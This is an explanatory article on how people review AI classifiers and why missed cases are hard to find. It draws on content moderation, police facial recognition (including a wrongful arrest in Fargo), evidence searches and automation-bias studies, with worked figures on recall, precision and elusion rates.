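# Human review of AI classifiers: checking for missed cases at scale

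## Two kinds of error and where human review sits

In human review of AI classifiers, people check the output of programs that search large collections for a few items of interest. These programs, called classifiers, sort items into "likely a case" and "not a case". Online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, police forces to spot wanted people in a crowd, and investigators to find evidence on seized phones and computers. A classifier can mark a harmless item (a false positive, or false alarm) or leave a real case unmarked (a false negative, or miss). Reviewers see false alarms every day because they receive only the marked items. The misses stay mixed in with a far larger number of harmless items.

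In September 2020, an Instagram post showed Squidward, a character from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, next to false or distorted claims about the Holocaust. According to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, users reported the post six times, and Meta's automated systems handled four of the reports and left it up. The Oversight Board, the appeals body that Meta created in 2020, later established that human reviewers had assessed the other two reports and found no violation. Meta had banned Holocaust denial by May 2023, when a user reported the post and appealed, but a policy left over from the pandemic closed the appeal automatically.

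tportal's *Razlog za zabrinutost?*, a Croatian account of reporting by the *Guardian*, describes how Bedfordshire Police used an AI tool named Nectar to go through more than 100,000 Romanian messages from 24 seized phones in a day. The police were investigating a gang that stole about £800,000 from cash machines. An official said that the tool flags talk of drugs, cash machines or weapons. If two gang members had arranged a theft with the words "same place as Tuesday, bring the blue bag", the tool could easily have left that message unmarked, and an investigator working from the marked messages would not have known it existed.

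That message is invented, but misses like this do happen. Between 2011 and 2018, the UK's Serious Fraud Office searched its evidence with faulty software, according to the law firm Hickman & Rose (2024). A search for a person's name missed documents where the name appeared inside an email address or at the end of a sentence.

The third case is live facial recognition. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a trial in Chelmsford in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras. The cameras compared each face with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system identified 50.7% of the people on the list. The rest passed without an alert, and the researchers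 could count them only because they knew beforehand who was on the list.

### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers give each item a score for how closely it resembles a case. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system flags only the items that score above it. In live face recognition, the score measures how similar a face in the video is to the best-matching image on the watchlist.

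The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of 401 volunteers walking through real crowds in London and Cardiff. Testers ran the footage once with the volunteers' pictures on a watchlist of about 180,000 images, to count correct matches, and once without them, to count false alerts.

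| Threshold | Listed people correctly matched | False alerts, as a share of passes by unlisted people | Number of false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminates every false alert but increases the share of listed people who pass unnoticed from about 6% to about 17%. The right setting depends on how much harm each error does, which the software cannot determine. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) records that the Police Chief Scientific Adviser advised against going above 55 because the system might miss dangerous offenders. He also doubted that going down to 51 was worthwhile, since it would raise identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points. Platforms face the same choice. Meta lowered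 its thresholds after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports the Oversight Board's view that this made Meta less likely to leave violating posts up and more likely to remove legitimate ones.

But the same threshold can produce different miss rates in different places, so a miss rate from one place is weak evidence about another. At a threshold of 55, Corsight software found 50.7% of listed people in the Cambridge trial and 89% in the laboratory's test. The streets, cameras and volunteers all differed. Even within the laboratory's footage, the figure ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

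### Where people come in

Human review can happen before anyone acts on a flag. According to a document published by the UK Parliament, an officer using live face recognition in Britain first decides whether an alert is reasonable and only then whether to approach the person. The manager of the Nectar programme likewise says that a person has to confirm what the tool suggests. Platforms are less uniform. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes classifiers sorting posts into those to keep up, take down or send to human review, so reviewers see only some of the flagged posts. A post also has to rank high enough to be reviewed. The digital rights group EFF discusses a Polish Facebook post from April 2023 attacking trans people, which Meta's systems failed to prioritise for review. A reviewer who eventually saw it judged it "non-violating".

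Errors can also reach human reviewers through appeals. Users can contest the removal of their own posts or a decision to leave up a post they reported. But an appeal may never reach a person. Quartz reports a case from the same conflict in which Meta's systems removed a video and then rejected the user's appeal, both based on a classifier score. Appeals also depend on someone noticing the error, and people are more likely to notice that their own post was removed than that a stranger's post should have been.

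The remaining route is an audit, in which people examine a selection of items afterwards to find out how well the system works. An audit can include unflagged items if its designer chooses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, cite Facebook's account of one such audit, in which the company samples content that users have seen and labels it to find out how much should not have been there. Live face recognition by British police leaves much less to audit, because they must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone the system does not match, including any wanted person it failed to recognise.

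### Counting the errors

Every item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the classifier flagged it and whether it is a real case. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 items contains 5,000 real cases, and the classifier flags 6,000 items, of which 4,000 are real.

| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 (true positives) | 2,000 (false positives) | 6,000 |
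| Unflagged | 1,000 (false negatives) | 993,000 (true negatives) | 994,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are real cases, here 0.5%. Platforms often weight it by views, so that widely seen posts count for more. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, here 4,000 out of 6,000, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flagged, here 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. These figures are plausible for text. *A Feasibility Experiment on the Application of Predictive Coding to Instant Messaging* (2025), which treated a day's workplace chat as one document, reports a precision of about 61% at 80% recall.

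Recall depends on what counts as the collection. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers and vendors measure document searches, defines it as the share of relevant documents in the entire collection that the whole effort retrieves, whether by keywords, software or people. If investigators discard half the messages with a keyword search and then run a classifier over the rest, any real cases in the discarded half still count as misses, but a vendor's recall figure for the classifier alone leaves them out.

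Two rates describe the misses. The false negative rate is the share of real cases that the classifier missed, or one minus recall. Here it is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. The elusion rate, also called the false omission rate, is the share of unflagged items that are real cases. Here it is 1,000 out of 994,000, or about 0.1%. The false negative rate is roughly 200 times the elusion rate, although both count the same 1,000 misses. Some papers call the elusion rate a false negative rate. Wei and colleagues, for example, use "false negative rate" for the proportion of violations among content that is still visible on a moderated system. A reader who mistook an elusion rate of 0.1% for a false negative rate would conclude that the classifier had caught 99.9% of the real cases, when it had caught 80%.

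The elusion rate is still worth having, because one can work back from it to recall:

recall = flagged real cases ÷ (flagged real cases + elusion rate × unflagged items)

Small differences in the elusion rate matter because the rate is multiplied by the large number of unflagged items. If the rate were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the flagged items unchanged, the classifier would miss nearly 2,000 cases and recall would drop from 80% to 67%.

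False alarm rates can also mislead, depending on the denominator. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. That rate divides the false alerts by everyone who walked past, so it is not the share of alerts that were wrong, which is one minus precision. In the million-item collection, 2,000 false alarms are 0.2% of the harmless items but a third of the flagged ones. Neither kind of rate measures how many listed people the cameras missed.

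### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of items the classifier labeled correctly. In the million-item collection, the classifier correctly flagged 4,000 items and correctly passed 993,000, so its accuracy is 99.7%. A program that flagged nothing would score 99.5%, because 995,000 of the items are harmless.

Wei and colleagues demonstrate the problem on 1.7 million reader comments from an archive of news-site discussions. At least ten people had labelled each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic. About 100,000 comments, or 5.9%, were toxic. The researchers then built a deliberately simple filter, which removed comments containing any of the ten words that a statistical model had identified as the strongest signs of toxicity. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but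 its recall was 33%, so two thirds of the toxic comments stayed up. These missed comments made up 4.1% of everything the filter let through.

Removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate, so the filter's accuracy is less than a percentage point better than having no filter. This matters because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and the legal meaning of that word is still unsettled. Precision and recall are harder to inflate in this way because neither counts the many harmless items that the classifier correctly left alone.

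Wei and colleagues could calculate the recall of their filter because people had already labelled all 1.7 million comments, including those it let through. The operator of a working system has no such labels, but can learn about precision from routine review by counting the false alarms that reviewers recognise among the flagged items. Reviewing those items more carefully cannot raise recall. If reviewers read all 6,000 flagged items in the million-item collection and make no mistakes, they will clear the 2,000 false alarms and act only on real cases. They will not see the 1,000 missed cases, so recall will still be 80%.

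The Serious Fraud Office faced this problem when it went back over its old searches. It reviewed at least 66 past cases and reported nothing that cast doubt on a conviction, but the Law Gazette notes that it is unclear in how many of them staff ran the search terms again. Rerunning the terms matters because a reviewer who only rereads the documents a faulty search returned will not see the ones it left out.

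An item goes to review when the classifier flags it, but the thousand missed cases are unflagged, like the 993,000 harmless items around them. A reviewer who opens unflagged items at random will find a missed case about once in every thousand, so the amount of reading soon becomes the obstacle.

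## Reviewing what the classifier flagged

Reviewing the flagged items is a much smaller job. The million-item collection has 6,000 of them, and one person spending a minute on each could read them all in 100 hours. Two in three are real cases, compared with one in 200 across the whole collection. The higher rate helps reviewers, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

A false alarm also affects someone who may object, such as a person the police stop by mistake. When a classifier overlooks a message on a seized phone, there is no such person. But people can only object to a flag they know about, and by the time they learn of it, it has often harmed them.

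### From flag to decision

Flagged items first enter a queue, which the operator may sort by score, the seriousness of the suspected offence or how quickly a post is spreading. If there are more flags than reviewers can handle, the sorting determines which ones go unread, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens to those. A platform, for example, can remove the unread posts automatically or leave them up.

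The reviewer needs enough evidence to judge the item. A message reading "bring it at nine" means little without the conversation around it. To check a face match, a reviewer needs to see both pictures and know where each came from. Many systems also show the classifier's score or verdict. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues warn in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) that seeing this can make people less likely to notice a false match. An operator can reduce the risk by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score or verdict.

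The reviewer confirms the flag, dismisses it or passes it on. Doubtful items go to a second reviewer, whose opinion is most useful if they do not know the first reviewer's decision. If the person affected appeals, someone who had no part in the decision should review the item. Successful appeals give the operator some evidence about errors, although many people never appeal.

### Estimating precision from a sample

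If every flag leads to a decision about a person, someone has to review all 6,000. To estimate precision, a few hundred are enough. Suppose an auditor draws 400 flagged items at random and finds that 267 of them, or 67%, are real cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 400) = 0.046

Precision therefore probably lies between 62% and 71%. A sample of 100 would give a margin of about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 would give about 3. The number of flagged items hardly affects the margin. If the classifier had flagged 600,000 items, a sample of 400 would still estimate precision to within 5 points.

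The sample for estimating precision has to come from everything the classifier flagged, including items that the system handled automatically. If reviewers work only on the highest-scoring flags, their records will probably overstate the classifier's precision, since high-scoring items are more likely to be real. Every false alarm that reviewers mistakenly accept as real also raises the estimate.

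### How well people check face matches

Edakoth and colleagues measured how often people catch a false match. They ran four commercial face recognition algorithms of similar accuracy on good-quality, passport-style pictures of about 2,000 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons. For each algorithm they set thresholds by false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the algorithm wrongly accepts. The rates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

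The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands by score and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. They added three correct matches that had only just passed the strictest threshold. The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person, without seeing the algorithm's decision. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

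| False match rate of the band | False matches that reviewers accepted | False matches that reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 79% |

The paper gives the first and last acceptance rates directly, and its statistics on reviewers' sensitivity imply the middle one. Even untrained people removed most of the false matches, but they did worse in the strictest band, where the faces looked most alike. At the highest threshold, wrong acceptances more than doubled and detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. These results do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that detection fell by "more than half".

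A strict setting still leaves fewer errors overall. In ten million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and a rate of one in 100,000 produces 100. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the 10,000 and 21% of the 100, about 850 false matches remain after review at the loose setting and about 21 at the strict one. Those few are also the most convincing, so an officer who sees one has little reason to doubt it.

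The choice of algorithm also mattered. In the strictest band, the sensitivity statistics imply that reviewers accepted about 29% of the false matches from one algorithm and about 17% from two of the others, even though all four had similar error rates without human review. A police force that compared only those error rates could therefore buy a system whose mistakes its officers are more likely to miss.

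These percentages will not carry over exactly to police work. The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, so their volunteers probably did worse than they would have on typical false matches. But police work is harder in other ways. The pictures are often poor, the databases are much larger and so contain more lookalikes, and officers may have to choose from a list of candidates.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

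In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, a CNN report by Sottile, describes how investigators had connected her to several bank frauds in and around Fargo. Police in West Fargo had searched Clearview AI's database of billions of photos from the internet and shared the result with Fargo's detectives.

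A person checked the match. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a Fargo detective compared Lipps's driving licence photo and social media accounts with surveillance video of a woman withdrawing money. Lipps then became a suspect.

But West Fargo had searched for the face on a fake ID, not for the woman in the video. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos. He pointed out that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match to that photo would therefore not have identified the thief.

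Comparing the faces again also added less than the detective may have thought. A search through billions of photos is likely to find someone who resembles the person in the picture, whether or not it finds the right person. Lipps was already a candidate because of her resemblance, so a second look at her face mostly repeated evidence the police already had.

Her bank records, a different kind of evidence, showed her making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Her defence lawyer presented them in December, and the detective, the state's attorney and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. The match may not account for all of that time. Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether she had stayed in the Tennessee jail because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition.

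The dismissal left prosecutors free to bring the charges again, and the courts have not settled who was at fault. Lipps filed a federal lawsuit in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Lipps claims that the detective sought the warrant without corroborating the match, and that she did not look like the woman in the video (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The city denies breaking the law and maintains that investigators also used other methods, but it acknowledges that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). By December, the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton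 resident’s $10 million suit*).

Fargo now has a written procedure, the Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which took effect in March. Under it, a match is only a lead, and officers may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. A supervisor must approve each search beforehand. Officers should submit every picture from the incident, and they may no longer use another police department's system. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the officer and a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence, such as bank records, supports the match. The head of investigations reviews the department's searches and their outcomes every month.

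ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists other cases like Lipps's from Detroit, New York, Phoenix and elsewhere. The list leaves out false matches that officers checked and rightly discarded, so it cannot show how often human review fails.

### When reviewers dismiss real cases

Reviewers can also dismiss a flag that was right. In the face recognition study, the volunteers rejected 33% of the pairs that showed the same person. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. They also note that nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

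In the million-item collection, reviewers who recognised 67% of real cases would confirm 2,680 of the 4,000 that the classifier had correctly flagged and dismiss the other 1,320. If they also accepted 8.5% of the 2,000 false alarms, or 170, then 94% of the confirmed items would be real, compared with 67% of the flagged items before review. But the whole process would find only 54% of the real cases, down from 80% for the classifier alone. The reviewers would be responsible for more than half of the 2,320 missed cases.

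*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) explores the same trade-off by simulating a security team protecting a computer network. The simulation uses illustrative numbers and involves no real attacks or analysts. Three automatic detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews a random share of the alerts and confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms among them. The system acts automatically on every alert the analyst doesn't review.

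| Share of alerts reviewed | Probability that the system acts on an attack | Probability that it acts on a harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Detection falls because the analyst wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real attacks they review. With full review, the analyst sees every attack the detectors flagged, so detection drops to 90% of 0.984, or 0.885. The analyst also removes nearly all the false alarms. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events would include 200 attacks. Over those events, going from 12% review to full review would result in 17 more missed attacks and about 1,170 fewer false alarms. Full review is therefore better unless missing an attack does more harm than about 70 false alarms.

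Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that it is best to review some alerts but not all. Their formulas do not show this if the detectors' thresholds stay fixed, because each additional alert reviewed then has the same average effect on misses and false alarms. If reviewing one alert is worthwhile, so is reviewing all of them, unless something else changes along the way, such as the analyst getting tired.

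The result also depends on what the system does with unreviewed alerts. In the simulation, it acts on them. If it ignored them instead, more review would mean fewer misses. Reviewing 12% of alerts would catch only about 11% of attacks, while full review would still catch 88.5%. Live face recognition in Britain is closer to a system that ignores unreviewed alerts, because an officer assesses each alert first. Automatic removal of posts is closer to the simulation.

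### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules for human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a street, but not ordinary content moderation. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

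For remote biometric identification, Article 14 adds that nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Since police and border agencies are among the main users of these systems, the exception could remove the rule from many of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

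None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will apply to biometric identification from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree reduces the number of false matches accepted but increases the number of true matches rejected. If two people made independent mistakes at the rates in the strictest band of the face recognition study, both would accept a false match about 4% of the time, compared with 21% for one person. But they would both accept a true match only 45% of the time, compared with 67% for one person. In practice both changes would be smaller, because a pair of lookalikes that fools one reviewer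 will often fool another. A second officer comparing the same faces in Fargo would also not have discovered that West Fargo had searched the photo on the fake ID.

The two-person rule, like Fargo's new policy, covers only the matches a system produces. When a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, there is no identification to verify. Fargo's policy warns that a search result cannot definitively rule a person out, but it requires further evidence only to confirm an identification, not to check whether a search missed someone.

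Checking one match can also distract investigators from looking for the right person. The state's intelligence centre has staff trained in face recognition, but Fargo's detectives did not send it the surveillance photos until March 2026, after Lipps had spent more than five months in custody. The centre identified other potential suspects.

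## Why people cannot read everything it did not flag

At one item a minute, one person could read the 6,000 flagged items in the million-item collection in 100 hours, finding 40 real cases an hour. Reading the other 994,000 items would take about 16,600 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Those items contain 1,000 missed cases, so a reader who recognised every one would find one every 16.6 hours on average, or about two working days. Reading the flagged items therefore finds more than 600 times as many cases per hour.

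The time needed to find each missed case depends on the reading speed and the elusion rate:

hours per missed case = 1 ÷ (items read per hour × elusion rate)

When cases are rare, the elusion rate is close to prevalence × (1 − recall), which here is 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. In the table, one figure changes at a time and precision stays at two in three.

| Change | Missed cases | Hours to read all unflagged items | Hours per missed case |
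|---|---|---|---|
| None (prevalence 0.5%, recall 80%, 60 items an hour) | 1,000 | 16,600 | 16.6 |
| Prevalence 5% | 10,000 | 15,700 | 1.6 |
| Prevalence 0.05% | 100 | 16,700 | 167 |
| Recall 50% | 2,500 | 16,600 | 6.6 |
| Recall 95% | 250 | 16,500 | 66 |
| 600 items an hour | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.7 |

As a classifier improves, reviewers find fewer missed cases among the items it did not flag. At 95% recall, each missed case takes four times as long to find as at 80%, while the total reading time hardly changes. Reading faster shortens both times, but six seconds per item, though enough to spot an open threat, is probably not enough to work out that "same place as Tuesday" refers to a theft.

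### When people can read everything

People can read everything when the collection is small, or when missing a case would do enough harm to justify the time. One person could read 5,000 messages from a single phone in about two weeks. The 100,000 messages that Bedfordshire Police put through Nectar would take about 1,700 hours, so ten Romanian speakers could finish them in about a month. A police force might assign that many people to a murder case, but is unlikely to do so for every theft.

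Some breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram because, although cancer is rare among the women screened, overlooking it can be fatal. Even so, hospitals are looking for ways to save time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent readings by radiologists and found about as many cancers, although 38% more cases went to arbitration. One radiologist still read every image and could catch a cancer that the software missed.

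### How many moderators Twitter would have needed

Large platforms are at the other extreme. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined a single day on Twitter, now X, in September 2022. The researchers sampled 540,000 original tweets from that day's 375 million public tweets and retweets, and three native speakers labelled each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets broke Twitter's rule against hate speech, or about 225,000 tweets a day. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets in the sample were still online.

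The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier scores every tweet and moderators read the highest-scoring ones first. For each language, they calculated how many tweets the moderators could get through in a day:

tweets reviewed = moderators × 100 tweets an hour × 8 hours ÷ 3 reviewers per tweet

Each additional moderator can therefore read about 267 more tweets a day. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from a report that X filed under EU law in 2023, and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech, because 31% of moderators' decisions in 2024 concerned it. They divided the number of tweets these moderators could read by the number posted in that language to get the share that could be reviewed, then counted how many hateful tweets scored high enough to fall within that share.

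With that staffing, moderators would have reached about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German, the lowest and highest figures reported among six languages. Reaching 80% in all eight languages would have required 26,654 moderator positions and 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The study's cost figures imply about 300 of those positions for German and 7,100 for English. Most of the rest would have gone to languages where the classifiers work less well.

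Even those 26,654 moderators would read only about 7 million tweets a day, or 7% of the roughly 98 million original tweets posted in the eight languages. Reading every tweet once would take about 120,000 moderators. The smaller group would leave about 91 million tweets unread, of which about 45,000, or one in 2,000, would be hateful. A person reading 100 of these tweets an hour would need about 20 hours to find a hateful one, slightly longer than in the million-item collection.

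These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Three reviewers per tweet is probably more than platforms use. If only one person reviewed each tweet, at 200 tweets an hour, the number of positions needed would drop from 26,654 to 4,442. Twitter may also have had more moderators in 2022, before it cut its workforce. But the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the study's own labellers agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neither.

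Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their evidence is strongest for reducing how often people see hate speech. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of the engagement. If moderators also used early engagement to choose what to read, they could prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in English for about 1.3% of revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets themselves would cost 8.2%. Police searching a phone cannot save money this way, because a message between two gang members may have only one reader and still be the evidence they need.

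### Lowering the threshold

An operator can lower the threshold so that reviewers see some of the missed cases. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which real cases become rarer as scores fall.

| Items flagged | Real cases flagged | Recall | Precision | Hours to review | Extra hours per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 67% | 100 | – |
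| 12,000 | 4,400 | 88% | 37% | 200 | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 4,700 | 94% | 12% | 667 | 1.6 |
| 200,000 | 4,900 | 98% | 2.5% | 3,333 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 16,667 | 133 |

Going from 6,000 flags to 12,000 doubles the work but finds 400 more cases at 15 minutes each, which most operators would probably accept. The last 100 cases take 133 hours each. The extra hours per case are a better guide to how far to go than precision, which averages the new flags with the old ones. For example, going from 12,000 flags to 40,000 leaves a queue in which 12% of items are real cases, but only about 1% of the 28,000 added items are.

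The Twitter data show a similar pattern. About half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2% by score, so a lower threshold would find many of them. But false alarms were common even among the highest-scoring 0.5%, where 38% of tweets were rude or aggressive without attacking a protected group.

A lower threshold mainly helps with cases that scored just below the old one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 online comments, of which 316 were toxic. The 120 toxic comments the classifier missed tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. Some comments like these may score no higher than small talk, so the threshold would have to drop almost to zero to include them.

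### Having a second model read everything

A second model can read all 994,000 unflagged items far more cheaply than people can. Suppose that, like the first, it has 80% recall and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless items. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would find 800 of the 1,000 missed cases and raise recall to 96%. It would also add about 2,000 false alarms, so people would need 47 hours to check another 2,800 items. But if both models had trouble with the same messages and the second found only 200 of the missed cases, recall would rise to 84%.

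The operator cannot easily tell how much the two models' mistakes overlap. If the second model finds few new cases, there may be few left to find, or both models may be missing the same ones. The same problem arises when auditors use a model to label a sample.

A second model sometimes catches a case that the first misses. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, includes the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. OLMo-2-7B did not flag it, but Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did.

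But a model from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the test questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. The rate was 46.5% for one pair of models and 2.1% for another. An operator should therefore test how much two models' mistakes overlap before relying on the second.

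A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the answers alone did not show which model to believe. In screening, an operator does not need to know which model is right, because people can review every item that any model flags and decide for themselves. However, each model adds its own false alarms to the review queue.

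Most models do poorly on some kinds of case. *GMP* (2026) tested models released in 2025 on posts that could break several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but 0.54 when rare violations, such as drug abuse and disability discrimination, counted as much as common ones. Results also vary between tasks. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the four set-ups that used models other than Gemini each found at most half of the harmful videos. But in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which checked whether videos were suitable for advertisers, Gemini models consistently found over 90% of the relevant videos, although human reviewers did better overall.

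A search that works differently from the classifier may find more. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) started with images that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful and, for each one, retrieved the most similar unlabelled post. An approximation of Bluesky's automatic rules flagged 47 of the 336 retrieved posts. Two people checked the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe, or about one in eight. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 60 posts an hour would find more than seven missed cases an hour. But this method finds only misses that resemble cases the platform has already caught, so it cannot show how many other misses there are.

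### Watching alongside the classifier

In some settings, a person can watch the same events as the software and try to catch what it misses. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over about an hour, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a program that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the program could fail and that the instruments were always right. The other students had only the instruments.

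The program gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students without the program missed an average of 0.18 of those six, so they caught 97%. Students with the program missed 2.44 and caught 59%. The report's discussion gives 65% for the second group, which looks like an error, because 65% is the share of the program's false instructions that these students followed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the 1999 paper on the experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and reports that students with the program missed 41% of these events, which supports the 59% figure.

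Overconfidence in the program does not seem to explain the difference. On average, the students thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. However, those who felt they could leave the monitoring to the program tended to miss more. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on software that supports doctors' decisions, proposes a similar explanation, that people take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, but does not test it.

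The program still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* also found that people searching images for a target did better with software that marked possible locations, even when the marks were right only half the time. Such aids can improve overall performance while making people worse at catching the software's misses. Whether they are worth using then depends on how serious those misses are. The problem does not appear in every task. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018), a simulated baggage-screening experiment, found no general difference between the effects of an aid's misses and those of its false alarms.

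Skitka also tested whether 144 other students would miss fewer unannounced events if they worked with a second person, saw a reminder to verify the program's instructions or were warned about typical mistakes. None of these reduced the number of events missed, but students who received the warning followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that experts also become less watchful and that simple practice does not prevent it. This happens when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they did in the simulator, so giving the person fewer other duties might help.

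People can check software by watching alongside it only if they have all the information it uses. The students had all their instruments on one screen. An officer standing beside a face recognition camera can see the people walking past but cannot remember thousands of faces on a watchlist. For a million stored messages, watching alongside the software would mean reading them all.

### Privacy and disturbing material

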